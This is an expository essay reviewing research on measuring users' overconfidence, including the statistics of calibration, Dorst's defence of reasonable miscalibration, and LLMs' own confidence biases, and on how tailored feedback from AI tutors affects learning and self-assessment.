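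In the first step, "capture", the language model GPT-5.2 reads each reflection and lists the concepts the student claims to know and those they claim not to know. Checked against 432 reflections that three experts labelled by hand, it scored an F1 of 96.7 out of 100 for "know" and 94.1 for "don't know". These scores are very good, but the task was to find explicit statements such as "I didn't understand recursion", and the system doesn't estimate how sure a student is. GPT-5.2 also extracts the course's concepts from the teaching materials and works out which ones depend on others. It did this less well, with F1 scores of about 76.

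Students don't mention every concept, so the "calibrate" step estimates whether they would claim to know the ones they left out. The system builds a graph that links students to the concepts they claim to know, and concepts to their prerequisites. A graph neural network, a model that learns from such links, then makes the estimates. If a student claims to understand logic circuits, for example, and most students who do so also claim to understand binary numbers, the network can infer that this student probably would too.

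Li and colleagues hid a fifth of the data and measured how well the network predicted it, using the area under the curve, or AUC. Like AUROC2, this is the chance of ranking a pair correctly, which here means scoring a concept a student claimed to know above one a student didn't claim to know. The network averaged 85.21%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without special weight on students' explicit admissions of not knowing something, the figure fell to 77.71%.

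The 85% is hard to interpret because some concepts are easy for nearly everyone and some students probably claim to know nearly everything. A program that used only these two patterns might do quite well, but the comparison methods didn't include one. The students also never rated the concepts they had left out, so there was no direct check on the inferences the system was built to make.

Only then do the test results come in. For each test question, the system compares whether the student got it right with whether they claimed, or would supposedly have claimed, to know the concept. It uses signal detection measures to summarise how well the claims match the results, and sorts students into five patterns:

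| Pattern | Test performance | Separates known from unknown concepts | Further criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | High | Well | – |
| Aware of limitations | Low | Well | – |
| Underconfident | High | Poorly | Often claims not to know things they get right |
| Overconfident | Low | Poorly | Often claims to know things they get wrong |
| Liberal criterion | High | Poorly | Claims to know most things |

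Students labeled "overconfident" here overestimate themselves, claiming to know more than their results support, but only low scorers get the label. A high scorer who claims to know everything, including what they get wrong, has a "liberal criterion" instead. High and low also mean above and below the group's median, so about half the students would count as poor judges of their own knowledge even if all of them judged it well. The results also come from few questions. One class of 148 students had 42 test items, and Rahnev found that measures of metacognition were unreliable even with 50 answers.

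This system measures competence only through tests and uses the reflections to identify what students think they know. An assistant that copied the method without the tests could list what a user claims to understand, but it would have no measure of competence to compare with those claims.

In the last step, "coach", the system gives each student feedback suited to their pattern, with advice written by GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues showed examples to 36 students and 11 instructors, who rated how useful each part was. The average rating was 4.20 out of 5 from students and 4.52 from instructors. The study didn't measure whether anyone learned more or became better at judging their own knowledge. Students gave their highest rating, 4.69, to the list of concepts a learner had got wrong, which comes straight from the test and needs no estimate of confidence. They gave 3.86 to the advice on monitoring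 their own knowledge.

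## From two estimates to a verdict of overconfidence

Suppose the assistant makes both estimates for the A/B tester and gets the 29-point gap from the earlier example. The user looks overprecise, but the gap is less reliable than either estimate used to calculate it.

### Subtracting one noisy number from another

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences rather than noise. It runs from 0 to 1. If two measures vary equally, the reliability of the difference between them is

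(r_xx + r_yy − 2r_xy) / (2 − 2r_xy)

Here r_xx is the reliability of the confidence estimate, r_yy is the reliability of the competence estimate, and r_xy is the correlation between the two. If both reliabilities are 0.7 and the correlation is 0.4, the formula gives 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5, so noise makes up half of the variation in the gap, compared with 30% of the variation in each estimate.

The gap is noisier because people who know more tend to be more confident, so the two estimates partly measure the same thing. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share but keeps the errors from both. If the estimates were uncorrelated, the gap would be as reliable as they are, but with a correlation of 0.6, its reliability would drop to 0.25.

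Suppose both estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, everything follows a bell curve, and the average user is well calibrated. If the assistant measures a gap of 20 points for one user, the best guess at the true gap is 10 points. The 95% range runs from about −6 to 26, so the assistant couldn't rule out that this user is slightly underconfident.

A reliability of 0.7 is probably too high for a competence estimate based on one message. If it were 0.4, the reliability of the gap would be 0.25.

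The formula also assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, which is doubtful when both come from the same text. For example, a short, blunt message from someone who is only in a hurry can look both confident and inexpert, which would raise the confidence estimate, lower the competence estimate, and create a false gap between them.

Even a perfectly reliable measure can be wrong about everybody. If an assistant underrates all its users by ten points, it will find ten points of overprecision in people who are well calibrated.

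### How many claims it would take

An assistant could skip the competence estimate and check the user's claims directly. If a well-calibrated user makes n independent claims with 80% confidence, the 95% margin of error on the share that are true is roughly

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

| Claims held at 80% confidence | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 |
| 30 | 14 |
| 62 | 10 |
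| 246 | 5 |

An assistant that judged people's overconfidence from ten claims, each made with 80% confidence, would be wrong quite often. About one in eight perfectly calibrated people would get six or fewer right, and so look overconfident by at least 20 points. About one in six people who are right only 60% of the time would get eight or more right, and so not look overconfident.

Few chats contain 62 claims that an assistant can check, let alone 62 that the user holds with the same confidence. The claims in a chat also tend to be true or false together. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) gives an extreme example. An urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails, and someone will draw one coin at random and toss it ten times. You should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads. But either all ten will or none will, so you will look miscalibrated even though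 you made no mistake.

The A/B tester might claim that the new page wins, that sign-ups will rise next month and that the company should use the same design elsewhere. All three claims rest on one test, so they may all be wrong if its result was a fluke. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, ten claims count as about 2.7 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 25 points to 48.

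The claims also aren't a random sample of what the user believes. People tend to ask for help with work they find difficult, where even a sensible person makes more mistakes than usual. The assistant can also bias the sample. If it looks for errors and then checks how sure the user sounded about each one, it will find overprecision in everyone, because people have some confidence in almost any claim they make. Dorst similarly points out that anyone taking a test will look too sure on the questions they got wrong and not sure enough on the ones they got right.

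### Half of the flags are wrong

Now suppose that 20% of users are markedly overprecise and that a detector is right 80% of the time, both about them and about everyone else. This is what would happen with 1,000 users:

| | Markedly overprecise | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 640 |

Half of the 320 people the detector flags aren't markedly overprecise, even though it classifies 80% of users correctly, because users who aren't markedly overprecise outnumber those who are by four to one. If only 10% of the 1,000 users were markedly overprecise, it would flag 80 people correctly and 180 incorrectly, so about 69% of its flags would be wrong. For 90% of its flags to be correct in that case, it would need to classify about 99% of each group correctly.

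An accuracy of 80% is slightly optimistic. If people's gaps follow a bell curve and "markedly overprecise" means the top fifth, a measure with a reliability of 0.5 can correctly classify about 77% of the people in that fifth and, at the same time, about 77% of everyone else.

A second flag would help if it came from independent evidence. In the first example, where 20% of users are markedly overprecise, 80% of the people flagged twice would be markedly overprecise. But another message from the same person may not be independent evidence. Someone who writes bluntly, or in a second language, could be wrongly flagged every time for the same reason.

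Nobody knows what percentage of users are markedly overprecise. It depends on where one draws the line and what people are asking about. Whether a flag this weak is worth acting on also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Confident people aren't usually the low scorers

The Dunning-Kruger pattern also doesn't justify inferring that a very confident user is probably a low scorer. It describes how people already known to have low scores overestimate themselves, which doesn't show how many confident people have low scores.

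The formula that reproduced the pattern earlier, guess = 62 + 0.3 × (true percentile − 50), also shows what goes wrong here. If people's guesses scatter around it with a standard deviation of 15 points, the bottom quartile still overplace themselves most on average. But about half of the people who put themselves at the 75th percentile or higher are in the top quartile, and only about 6% are in the bottom quartile.

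These confident people do overplace themselves, guessing on average that they are at about the 85th percentile when they are at about the 70th. High confidence is therefore some evidence of overplacement, but it is also evidence of skill. An assistant that responded to it with a beginner's explanation would usually be talking down to someone who knew more than average.

McIntosh and colleagues also found in real data that people who knew less, or did worse, were less confident on average. The relationship was weak, so confidence isn't a good measure of skill, but an assistant that treated confidence as a sign of ignorance would be wrong more often than right.

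Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, go further and argue that overconfidence can be an honest signal of ability. In their theory, overconfidence leads to bad decisions, but able people lose less from these decisions and gain more when others recognise their ability. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, they analysed data from thousands of people using a method that allows for randomness in both scores and predictions, and found that the most able tended to be the most overconfident.

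That would reverse the usual inference, but it is a bold result. Overestimation grows with ability only if people's estimates rise by more than one point for each extra point of ability. On the course exam that Ehrlinger and colleagues studied, the slope was only about 0.32 after correction for the exam's unreliability, though those students were estimating their rank, and estimates of scores may behave differently. The backward inference fails either way, because confidence and skill tend to rise together.

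### A reasonable person can be wrong

Suppose the assistant somehow measured the user's calibration perfectly and found that they were right less often than they expected. It might still be wrong to call them overconfident. Dorst, a philosopher, argues that confidence can be warranted and still turn out to be badly miscalibrated. The argument concerns questions with two possible answers, where being too sure of an answer is overprecision, and it goes roughly like this:

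1. To call people overconfident is to criticise them. It means that they are surer than their evidence makes it reasonable to be.
2. Calibration studies don't measure how sure it would be reasonable to be. They measure how sure people are and how often they are right.
3. A shortage of right answers is therefore evidence of overconfidence only if we should expect reasonable people to be right about as often as they think.
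4. We should expect that if we know nothing relevant that they didn't know, and if their answers don't stand or fall together.
5. Once we have marked a test, we do know something they didn't, which is how many questions they got right overall.
6. If that number is surprisingly low, we should expect even reasonable people to look too sure. We have to work out how large that gap would be before we blame anyone for a larger one.

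The third premise matters because people can reason well from misleading evidence. Dorst imagines a student, Georgie, whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook. Many of her answers are wrong, but she is reasonable to trust the book. The A/B tester could be in the same position if their company's handbook recommends checking results every day, or if their software shows a green "winner" label whenever p falls below 0.05.

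Dorst thinks calibration can still be useful evidence about whether someone is overconfident. Imagine that Calvin is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and that we know nothing about the test that he didn't. Before seeing his results, we think the reasonable level of confidence is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. There is then a 37.5% chance that the reasonable level is below 75%, which would make Calvin substantially overconfident. If we learn that 70% of his answers were right, that chance rises to 78%.

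But suppose we also learn that the test was unexpectedly hard for him, so we should expect about ten points fewer right answers at any reasonable level of confidence. The same 70% now *lowers* the chance that he was substantially overconfident, from 37.5% to 22%, because it is about what we would expect from someone who was reasonably 80% sure.

Dorst then shows by simulation how a surprisingly low score could make a reasonable person look overconfident. Each question is a toss of a coin with its own bias, and an imaginary expert, Bianca, knows every bias exactly. On average, she is perfectly calibrated. But in rounds where only 60% of her guesses come true, her average confidence is still 72.7%, so she looks overconfident by nearly 13 points. The coins in those rounds tend to have weaker biases, which lowers her confidence, but she has also had bad luck that she couldn't foresee.

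To compare this with real people, Dorst asked 200 US residents which of two American cities had the larger population:

| Questions | Average confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Hard (under 75% answered correctly) | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy (over 75% answered correctly) | 84.7% | 92.1% |

When Dorst matched Bianca's rounds to the real scores, her confidence still predicted her accuracy better than the participants' confidence predicted theirs. A second version, in which her stated confidence varies randomly around the reasonable level, came close to the real results. A third version, which adds the possibility that a person's evidence on a whole subject is misleading, as Georgie's was, also fitted well. Dorst thought of applying this version only after seeing the data, and warns readers to treat the comparison with caution.

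The second version fit well, but it needed random variation with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, on a scale that runs only from 50% to 100%. Under that model, people might be reasonable on average, but their confidence in any particular answer could be far too high or far too low. The model also assumed that answers were independent, which Dorst admits is implausible here. Only 183 of eight million simulated tests produced a score of 51.5% or lower, and the real score on the hard questions was even lower.

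### Objections to Dorst

Psychologists argued about this long before Dorst's paper. Gerd Gigerenzer held that overconfidence could come from unrepresentative questions, and Kahneman and Tversky replied that probability judgments "should be calibrated". On their view, a person who is 80% sure of things that are true 60% of the time falls short of that standard, whatever the reason. Dorst would answer that, by this standard, Georgie is at fault for having a bad textbook, and even Bianca for having bad luck.

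The argument also relies on a principle that some philosophers reject: without special information, we should adopt whatever confidence would be reasonable for the person we are studying. Some think that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and others think that it can be reasonable to be unsure what one's evidence supports. Dorst accepts that the principle can fail in both cases, and leaves open whether calibration studies could then show anything about how reasonable people are.

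In a 2023 essay with Mandelkern, Dorst extends the defence to the 90% ranges that people give for quantities such as the length of the Nile. These ranges miss the right answer about half the time. In one study, people who had given ten such ranges estimated that only six were right, which suggests that they were never 90% sure. Dorst and Mandelkern think that people give narrow ranges because they are useful, just as it is more helpful for a guest to say they will arrive "around 5:30" than "between five and eight".

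A commenter on the essay objected that this doesn't make the answers rational, because giving a narrow range would still be a mistake if people understood what a 90% range was and were paid for good calibration. Dorst replied that most of these studies don't reward people properly, and that doing so is difficult because someone paid to get nine ranges out of ten right could give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain to be wrong. Dorst conceded that people might be making a mistake in the experiment, but thought the habit behind it could still make sense in everyday life.

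An assistant sees far more everyday conversation than answers to experimental questions. A user who writes "the migration will take two weeks" may just be giving a useful estimate. An assistant that read this as a claim of near-certainty would mistake ordinary conversation for overprecision.

An assistant should still correct mistakes. Georgie needs a new textbook, and the A/B tester needs to hear about repeated looks even if their handbook misled them. Dorst calls calibration scores a great guide to how wrong people's past judgments were and how they could do better. But the scores are poor evidence that a person reasons badly, and an assistant would have to conclude that before treating the person as generally overconfident.

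### The assistant as a faulty yardstick

Researchers who study calibration check people's answers against known answers, but an assistant has only its own judgment of whether the user is right, so its mistakes distort its estimate of the user's accuracy. Suppose it judges whether claims are true with 90% accuracy, and its errors are independent of the user's. A perfectly calibrated user who is right 80% of the time will seem to be right only 74% of the time, because the assistant rejects some of their correct claims and accepts a smaller number of their wrong ones.

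This hurts the best users most:

| How often the user is right | Apparent overprecision if the assistant is 90% accurate | If it is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 80% | 6 points | 12 points |
| 95% | 9 points | 18 points |

All three users are perfectly calibrated. The expert looks the most overconfident because the expert makes more correct claims that the assistant can wrongly reject. If the expert and the 90% accurate assistant disagree about whether a statement is true, the expert is right about 68% of the time.

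The user may also know things that the assistant doesn't. The A/B tester may have fixed the end date in advance, or seen an earlier test in which the same design won easily. Their certainty could be much more reasonable than the message suggests. Dorst expects this to be normal, since people usually have more evidence about their own answers than whoever is checking them. An assistant that reads one paragraph about a user's work can't see most of that evidence, so it can't tell how much confidence the evidence supports.

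An assistant's errors might not matter much if it could detect when it was likely to be wrong, but the evidence that assistants can do this is mixed. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews some studies that report something like self-monitoring in language models and others that find their confidence judgments far from effective. It also describes research in which models made false statements with high certainty across a range of tasks.

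Some of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points.

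They then tested whether a model's confidence depends on who gave the answer. They showed each model a question and one of its four possible answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The difference varied a lot between models, from less than two points for the largest Llama model on one measure to 46 for a Qwen model on another.

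The researchers tested all four answers to each question, three of which were wrong, so much of this extra confidence was misplaced. The models were generally better calibrated about answers that seemed to come from the user. If the same bias appears when an assistant disagrees with a user, the assistant will be too confident in its own answer and will overestimate how overconfident the user is. A possible remedy is to show the model its own answer as though the user had written it, then ask for a confidence rating. This improved calibration in the experiments without retraining.

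The six models were fairly small or old by late 2026, so stronger ones may do better. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve particular problems, then checked whether they did. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. Apart from the questions on which every model agreed, their confidence was almost unrelated to their performance.

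Moran and Whiting also looked at cases where one model said it could solve a problem and another said it couldn't. The more confident model was hardly more likely to succeed, and this advantage disappeared once they accounted for some models being better overall. So a model's confidence may reflect how difficult a statistics question is for language models in general, but be a poor guide to whether that particular model will get it wrong.

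Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because some models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Trying the problem first is sensible for an assistant, but it isn't self-knowledge. Before judging the A/B tester's certainty, an assistant could work out the false-positive rate for fourteen looks at the data and check its answer against a published table. It still couldn't learn from the calculation when the user had decided to stop.

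## What tailored feedback does to learning and self-assessment

Even if the assistant correctly concludes that the A/B tester is too sure of the result, it still has to decide what to write. It could explain the problem with repeatedly checking the results in one line or five paragraphs, before or after the polished summary. It could state the problem bluntly or soften it with praise for the rest of the experiment. It could also hint at the problem and let the user find it, ask when they decided to stop the test, or attach a warning to the summary.

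Whether any of these works depends on what the assistant is trying to improve:

| Outcome | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The person likes the reply | The user is pleased with the polished summary |
| Task performance | The work is better with the assistant's help | The summary claims no more than the test shows |
| Learning | The person can later do more without help | The user fixes the end date of the next test in advance |
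| Calibration | The person's later confidence matches their accuracy | The user is less sure of tests that stopped early, and no less sure of sound ones |

A reply can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the assistant corrects the summary without explaining why, the user gets an accurate summary but learns nothing about stopping rules.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, compared nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised maths with or without GPT-4. Students who had an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems than those without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. They didn't realise they had learned less. Another version withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped design. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm to exam results.

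### Fitting help to what people know

The best evidence for tailoring is about adapting to a learner's competence. Teaching that helps beginners can be useless to people who know more, or even hold them back, which psychologists call the *expertise reversal effect*. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tested students on coordinate geometry and divided them into a more and a less knowledgeable group. Within each group, they randomly assigned students to study worked examples or practise solving problems. The less knowledgeable students did significantly better on the final test if they had studied worked examples, but the choice of method made no significant difference for the more knowledgeable ones.

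The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains this by the limits of working memory. People who know a type of problem well can treat it as a single chunk. Beginners have to search for a solution by trial and error, which uses attention they need for learning. A worked example saves beginners this search, but experts don't need to search and still have to read the example. Worked examples also seem to help most when they give the reasons for each step, according to *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026).

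The latest meta-analysis, which Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues published in 2025, covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises the results. Beginners learned more with a lot of support than with a little, by 0.505 standard deviations, so the average beginner with a lot of support did better than about 69% of those with little. Students who knew a lot learned more with little support, by 0.428 standard deviations.

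Effects of this size would justify tailoring if an assistant could tell beginners from knowledgeable users. Suppose it gives full support by default and cuts it only for users it classifies as knowledgeable. If half of its users are beginners, this raises average learning compared with giving everyone full support, as long as the assistant classifies more than 54% of each group correctly. But GPT-4-Turbo labelled 76.5% of Copilot users as novices or beginners. If that were the real share, the assistant would have to classify more than 79% of each group correctly. These thresholds are rough, since the studies compared whole lessons and a chatbot user who gets too short an answer can ask for more.

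The studies also sorted students by knowledge rather than confidence. An overconfident beginner needs the same support as any other beginner. If an assistant mistakes their confidence for knowledge, it will give them less of the help they would have learned from.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tested tailoring in an AI assistant for a business software platform. People who used the platform at work answered two sets of eight questions from its certification exams, with ten minutes for each set. They had the ordinary assistant for one set and a personalised version for the other. The personalised version gave novices more detail, examples and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short answers with more jargon. These are the average scores on questions for which people consulted the assistant:

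| Group | People | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates | 4 | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts | 4 | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Everyone | 13 | 58.1% | 62.0% |

The overall gain is about a third of a question, and with 13 people it could easily be chance. People found the personalised assistant slightly more helpful but also reported more mental effort and frustration. Li and colleagues suspect that its longer answers for novices hindered them when time was short. Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit and found the personalised one more helpful in 79% of cases. A novice may therefore want a full explanation when they have time and a one-line answer when a deadline is close, even though their competence hasn't changed.

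The researchers set each person's level in advance, using their job and experience. Inferring it from messages would probably have been inaccurate. Novices often typed in the exam questions almost word for word, so their messages were longer and contained more jargon than the experts' messages. The language model that judged expertise rated the novices highest of the three groups. A system that relied on those ratings would have given novices the short, technical answers meant for experts.

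### Satisfaction

The results for satisfaction look better. Park and colleagues showed students two answers to each question without telling them which one fitted the level they had reported. Students rated the fitted answers 4.36 out of 5 and the others 3.71. In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated new answers to their old questions. They gave 3.59 to answers that ignored their level, 3.98 to answers fitted to the level ExPerT had inferred, and 4.01 to answers fitted to the level they had reported. So inferring a level satisfied these students about as well as asking for it.

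However, some of the gain may have come from the prompt rather than from the fitting itself. The prompt for the fitted answers included several paragraphs of advice on explaining things to people at different levels. Park and colleagues didn't test answers written for the wrong level, or for the same level every time, so we don't know how much the advice would have helped by itself. The quiz also can't show which kind of answer taught more, because every student had read both kinds before taking it.

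In the Copilot conversations, by contrast, Palta and colleagues found that satisfaction tended to be higher when Copilot answered at a proficient or expert level, even if the user seemed to be a novice. Satisfaction was lowest when the user seemed to know more than Copilot. But people at each level wrote more when Copilot answered at about their own level. An assistant that aimed for engagement would therefore give novices simpler answers than one that aimed for satisfaction.

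Neither result shows what would happen if Copilot changed its answers. The researchers didn't vary the level of the answers, and a language model estimated satisfaction from the text of each conversation. The answers GPT-4-Turbo labeled "expert" may just have been better. People may also write more because they are interested or confused.

Even a reliable measure of satisfaction would be weak evidence of learning. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) looked at 100 conversations in which students had rated ChatGPT's replies. The ratings had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether students were exploring ideas or just asking for answers, and no other measure of how students used ChatGPT correlated with satisfaction by more than 0.12. The study measured behaviour rather than test scores, so it doesn't show that satisfied students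 learned no more than others. Still, its results are a reason for caution, because Kobler and colleagues found that nine of ten recent papers testing such systems on real students relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning.

### Correcting confident mistakes

Memory experiments mostly find that, after feedback, people are more likely to correct mistakes they were confident about than mistakes they were unsure of. In a typical experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence in each answer, see the correct answers and then retake the test. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* suggests that this *hypercorrection effect* happens because people learn most when feedback contradicts what they expected. The effect is evidence against the argument that an assistant should push harder against confident mistakes because people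 cling to them.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory and can last at least a week. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) reports it among college students answering questions about their horticulture course. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) tested half of its participants immediately and half a week later, and found the effect in both groups. Some confident mistakes came back, though. People who forget the correction seem to fall back on the answer they had firmly believed, so the A/B tester may need a reminder before the next test.

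Prior knowledge may also explain part of the effect. In the horticulture class, students who already knew more about the subject tended to be more confident in their wrong answers and better at correcting them. A confident mistake may come from someone who knows a lot but has one fact wrong, and who can connect the correction to what they already know. Someone who is confident but knows very little might benefit less from being corrected.

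A wrong correction can stick as well. In *Memory and truth*, researchers gave some people false feedback after they made a mistake. The study's 24 participants were more likely to adopt the false answer if they had been confident in their original one. The correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.26 for true feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1. When researchers gave a false answer to people who had been right, confidence made no clear difference, but that test involved only 16 people. An assistant that is wrong about statistics could therefore replace a user's confident mistake with another mistake.

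These findings don't support harsher feedback. Participants saw the same correct answer whether they had been sure or unsure. If anything, the hypercorrection effect is a reason for an assistant not to treat confident people differently, since an ordinary correction already works well on them. However, the questions were factual and participants had no reason to doubt the experimenter, while the A/B tester has two weeks of work at stake and may reasonably wonder whether the assistant is right.

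### Training people to judge themselves

Correcting a mistake doesn't necessarily make someone better calibrated, but researchers have had some success training calibration directly. *Training for Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes an experiment in which people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions. After every session, they received detailed feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Their calibration improved considerably, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions gave much the same result.

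The improvement spread modestly to several similar tasks and not at all to two others. This suggests that an assistant would have trouble reducing a user's overconfidence about budgets by discussing A/B tests. Few users would supply enough checkable judgments for this kind of feedback anyway.

A shorter course can also help. In forecasting tournaments on world politics, Chang, Chen and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved people's accuracy scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. The course taught several reasoning techniques, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The score depends on both calibration and how well people tell likely events from unlikely ones, so the gain may not have come entirely from better calibration. Everyone in the training group took the course, so nobody had to work out beforehand who was overconfident.

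Seeing their results may not be enough to correct people's overconfidence. Hacker and colleagues asked college students to predict their scores on a series of exams. The students' predictions followed their earlier predictions more than their earlier results, and the weakest students remained very overconfident. Kruger and Dunning had more success with their lesson on the Wason puzzles, which taught people how to solve them and, as a side effect, lowered their estimates of their own performance. A short explanation of stopping rules may improve the A/B tester's calibration more than telling them they are miscalibrated.

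### When feedback makes things worse

Feedback can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis combined 607 effects from studies of feedback and performance. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Praise and criticism could both backfire, so negative feedback alone doesn't explain the harm.

Their explanation is that feedback can direct people's attention to the details of a task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves, and that it becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self. Someone who is wondering what a comment implies about their ability has less attention left for the work.

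In *The Power of Feedback*, Hattie and Timperley list some of the differences that Kluger and DeNisi found:

| Kind of feedback | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Feedback designed to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| A strong threat to self-esteem (compared with little threat) | 0.08 | 0.47 |

These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so they don't prove that praise or threats caused the difference. But they give reason to doubt both of the obvious ways to tailor feedback to confidence, which are lowering the confidence of people who seem too sure and reassuring those who don't. "You tend to be overconfident" is almost entirely about the person. Feedback about the task can be just as direct, such as "Fourteen looks at the data raise the false-positive rate to about one in five."

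Later meta-analyses also suggest that feedback helps by giving students information. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie's 2020 analysis of 435 studies found an average effect size of 0.48 on student learning, and feedback worked better when it contained more information. Van der Kleij and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis covered only computer-based feedback. Telling students whether they were right had almost no effect (0.05), giving the correct answer did better (0.32), and giving an explanation did best (0.49). The review of physicians' learning also concluded that feedback needs to include the correct answer. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found a similar benefit from explanations when students study other people's mistakes. Telling users only that they are wrong therefore does little good, however overconfident they are.

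### How AI help affects people's view of themselves

An assistant might cause some of the overconfidence it is trying to detect. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the problems without AI in earlier research, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most, disappeared. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

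The comparison with people who didn't use AI is fairly weak because the researchers took it from an earlier group instead of assigning people at random. But the result fits what happened to the Turkish students. When an assistant's answers come easily, people may take them as a sign of their own ability.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested whether a different kind of assistant could prevent this. They randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four versions:

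- The standard version gave a single, complete answer, much as ChatGPT does.
- The explain-back version asked people to restate each explanation in their own words, then commented on what they had written.
- The contrasting version offered counterarguments, plausible wrong answers and questions about how they differed from the right one.
- The hints version broke the problem into steps and held back the solution until people had tried.

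Every participant had 6 to 8 minutes to understand an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. Some did the puzzle first. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered a question that a researcher marked.

People with the standard assistant rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. With the explain-back version, they rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between perceived and actual understanding shrinks from about 28 points to about four. About two-thirds of the shrinkage comes from people understanding more, and the rest from rating themselves lower. This comparison is only a rough guide, because people rated their understanding rather than predicting their scores.

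The strongest result came from the hints version, whose users scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on the coin puzzle than people with the standard assistant. This was the only difference in marks that remained statistically significant after Eleftheriou and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The contrasting version required the most mental effort, yet its users reported the least frustration. That may be because they could skip the extra quizzes. They saw about 2.5 per task and answered fewer than one.

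However, the three alternatives also gave shorter answers than the standard assistant and came with summaries and quizzes that it lacked, so we can't tell which feature made the difference. The paper describes the explain-back group as faster on the concept task, but the sign of its test statistic suggests that they were slower. If so, they may have learned more partly because they spent longer on it. The researchers also tested people straight away, so they don't know how much anyone remembered later.

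Students may be less cooperative outside an experiment. Kobler and colleagues studied two AI tutors in the same biochemistry course. One asked guiding questions but gave in when students pressed it for an answer, while the other required them to show some understanding first. Students' resistance to guidance, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.16 with the first tutor to 0.33 with the second. The stricter tutor came later in the term, when exams were closer, which may explain some of the increase. Still, if an assistant holds back the polished summary until the A/B tester has worked out what was wrong, the tester may get the summary from another assistant.

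All of these designs treat everyone the same, so the assistant doesn't have to guess who is overconfident. Users who explain a concept badly find out that they didn't understand it, while the rest lose a minute or two.

### When to say nothing

Tailoring feedback also means knowing when to add nothing. *MetaCLASS* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) tested this by having nine open-weight language models read conversations with a student and choose a maths tutor's next move from 11 options, such as asking about the student's plan, pointing out a contradiction or staying silent. The best result for any model was 43.2% correct, on the easiest set of problems.

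The models were especially bad at staying silent when they should. Silence was the right choice on 41.7% of turns, but the larger models chose it only 6.6% of the time, although their instructions called for it on 35% to 50% of a tutor's turns. A Qwen model that reasoned before answering recognised 29% of the moments for silence, compared with about 6% for a version that didn't reason first. The models also asked students too often to reflect on how the problem had gone.

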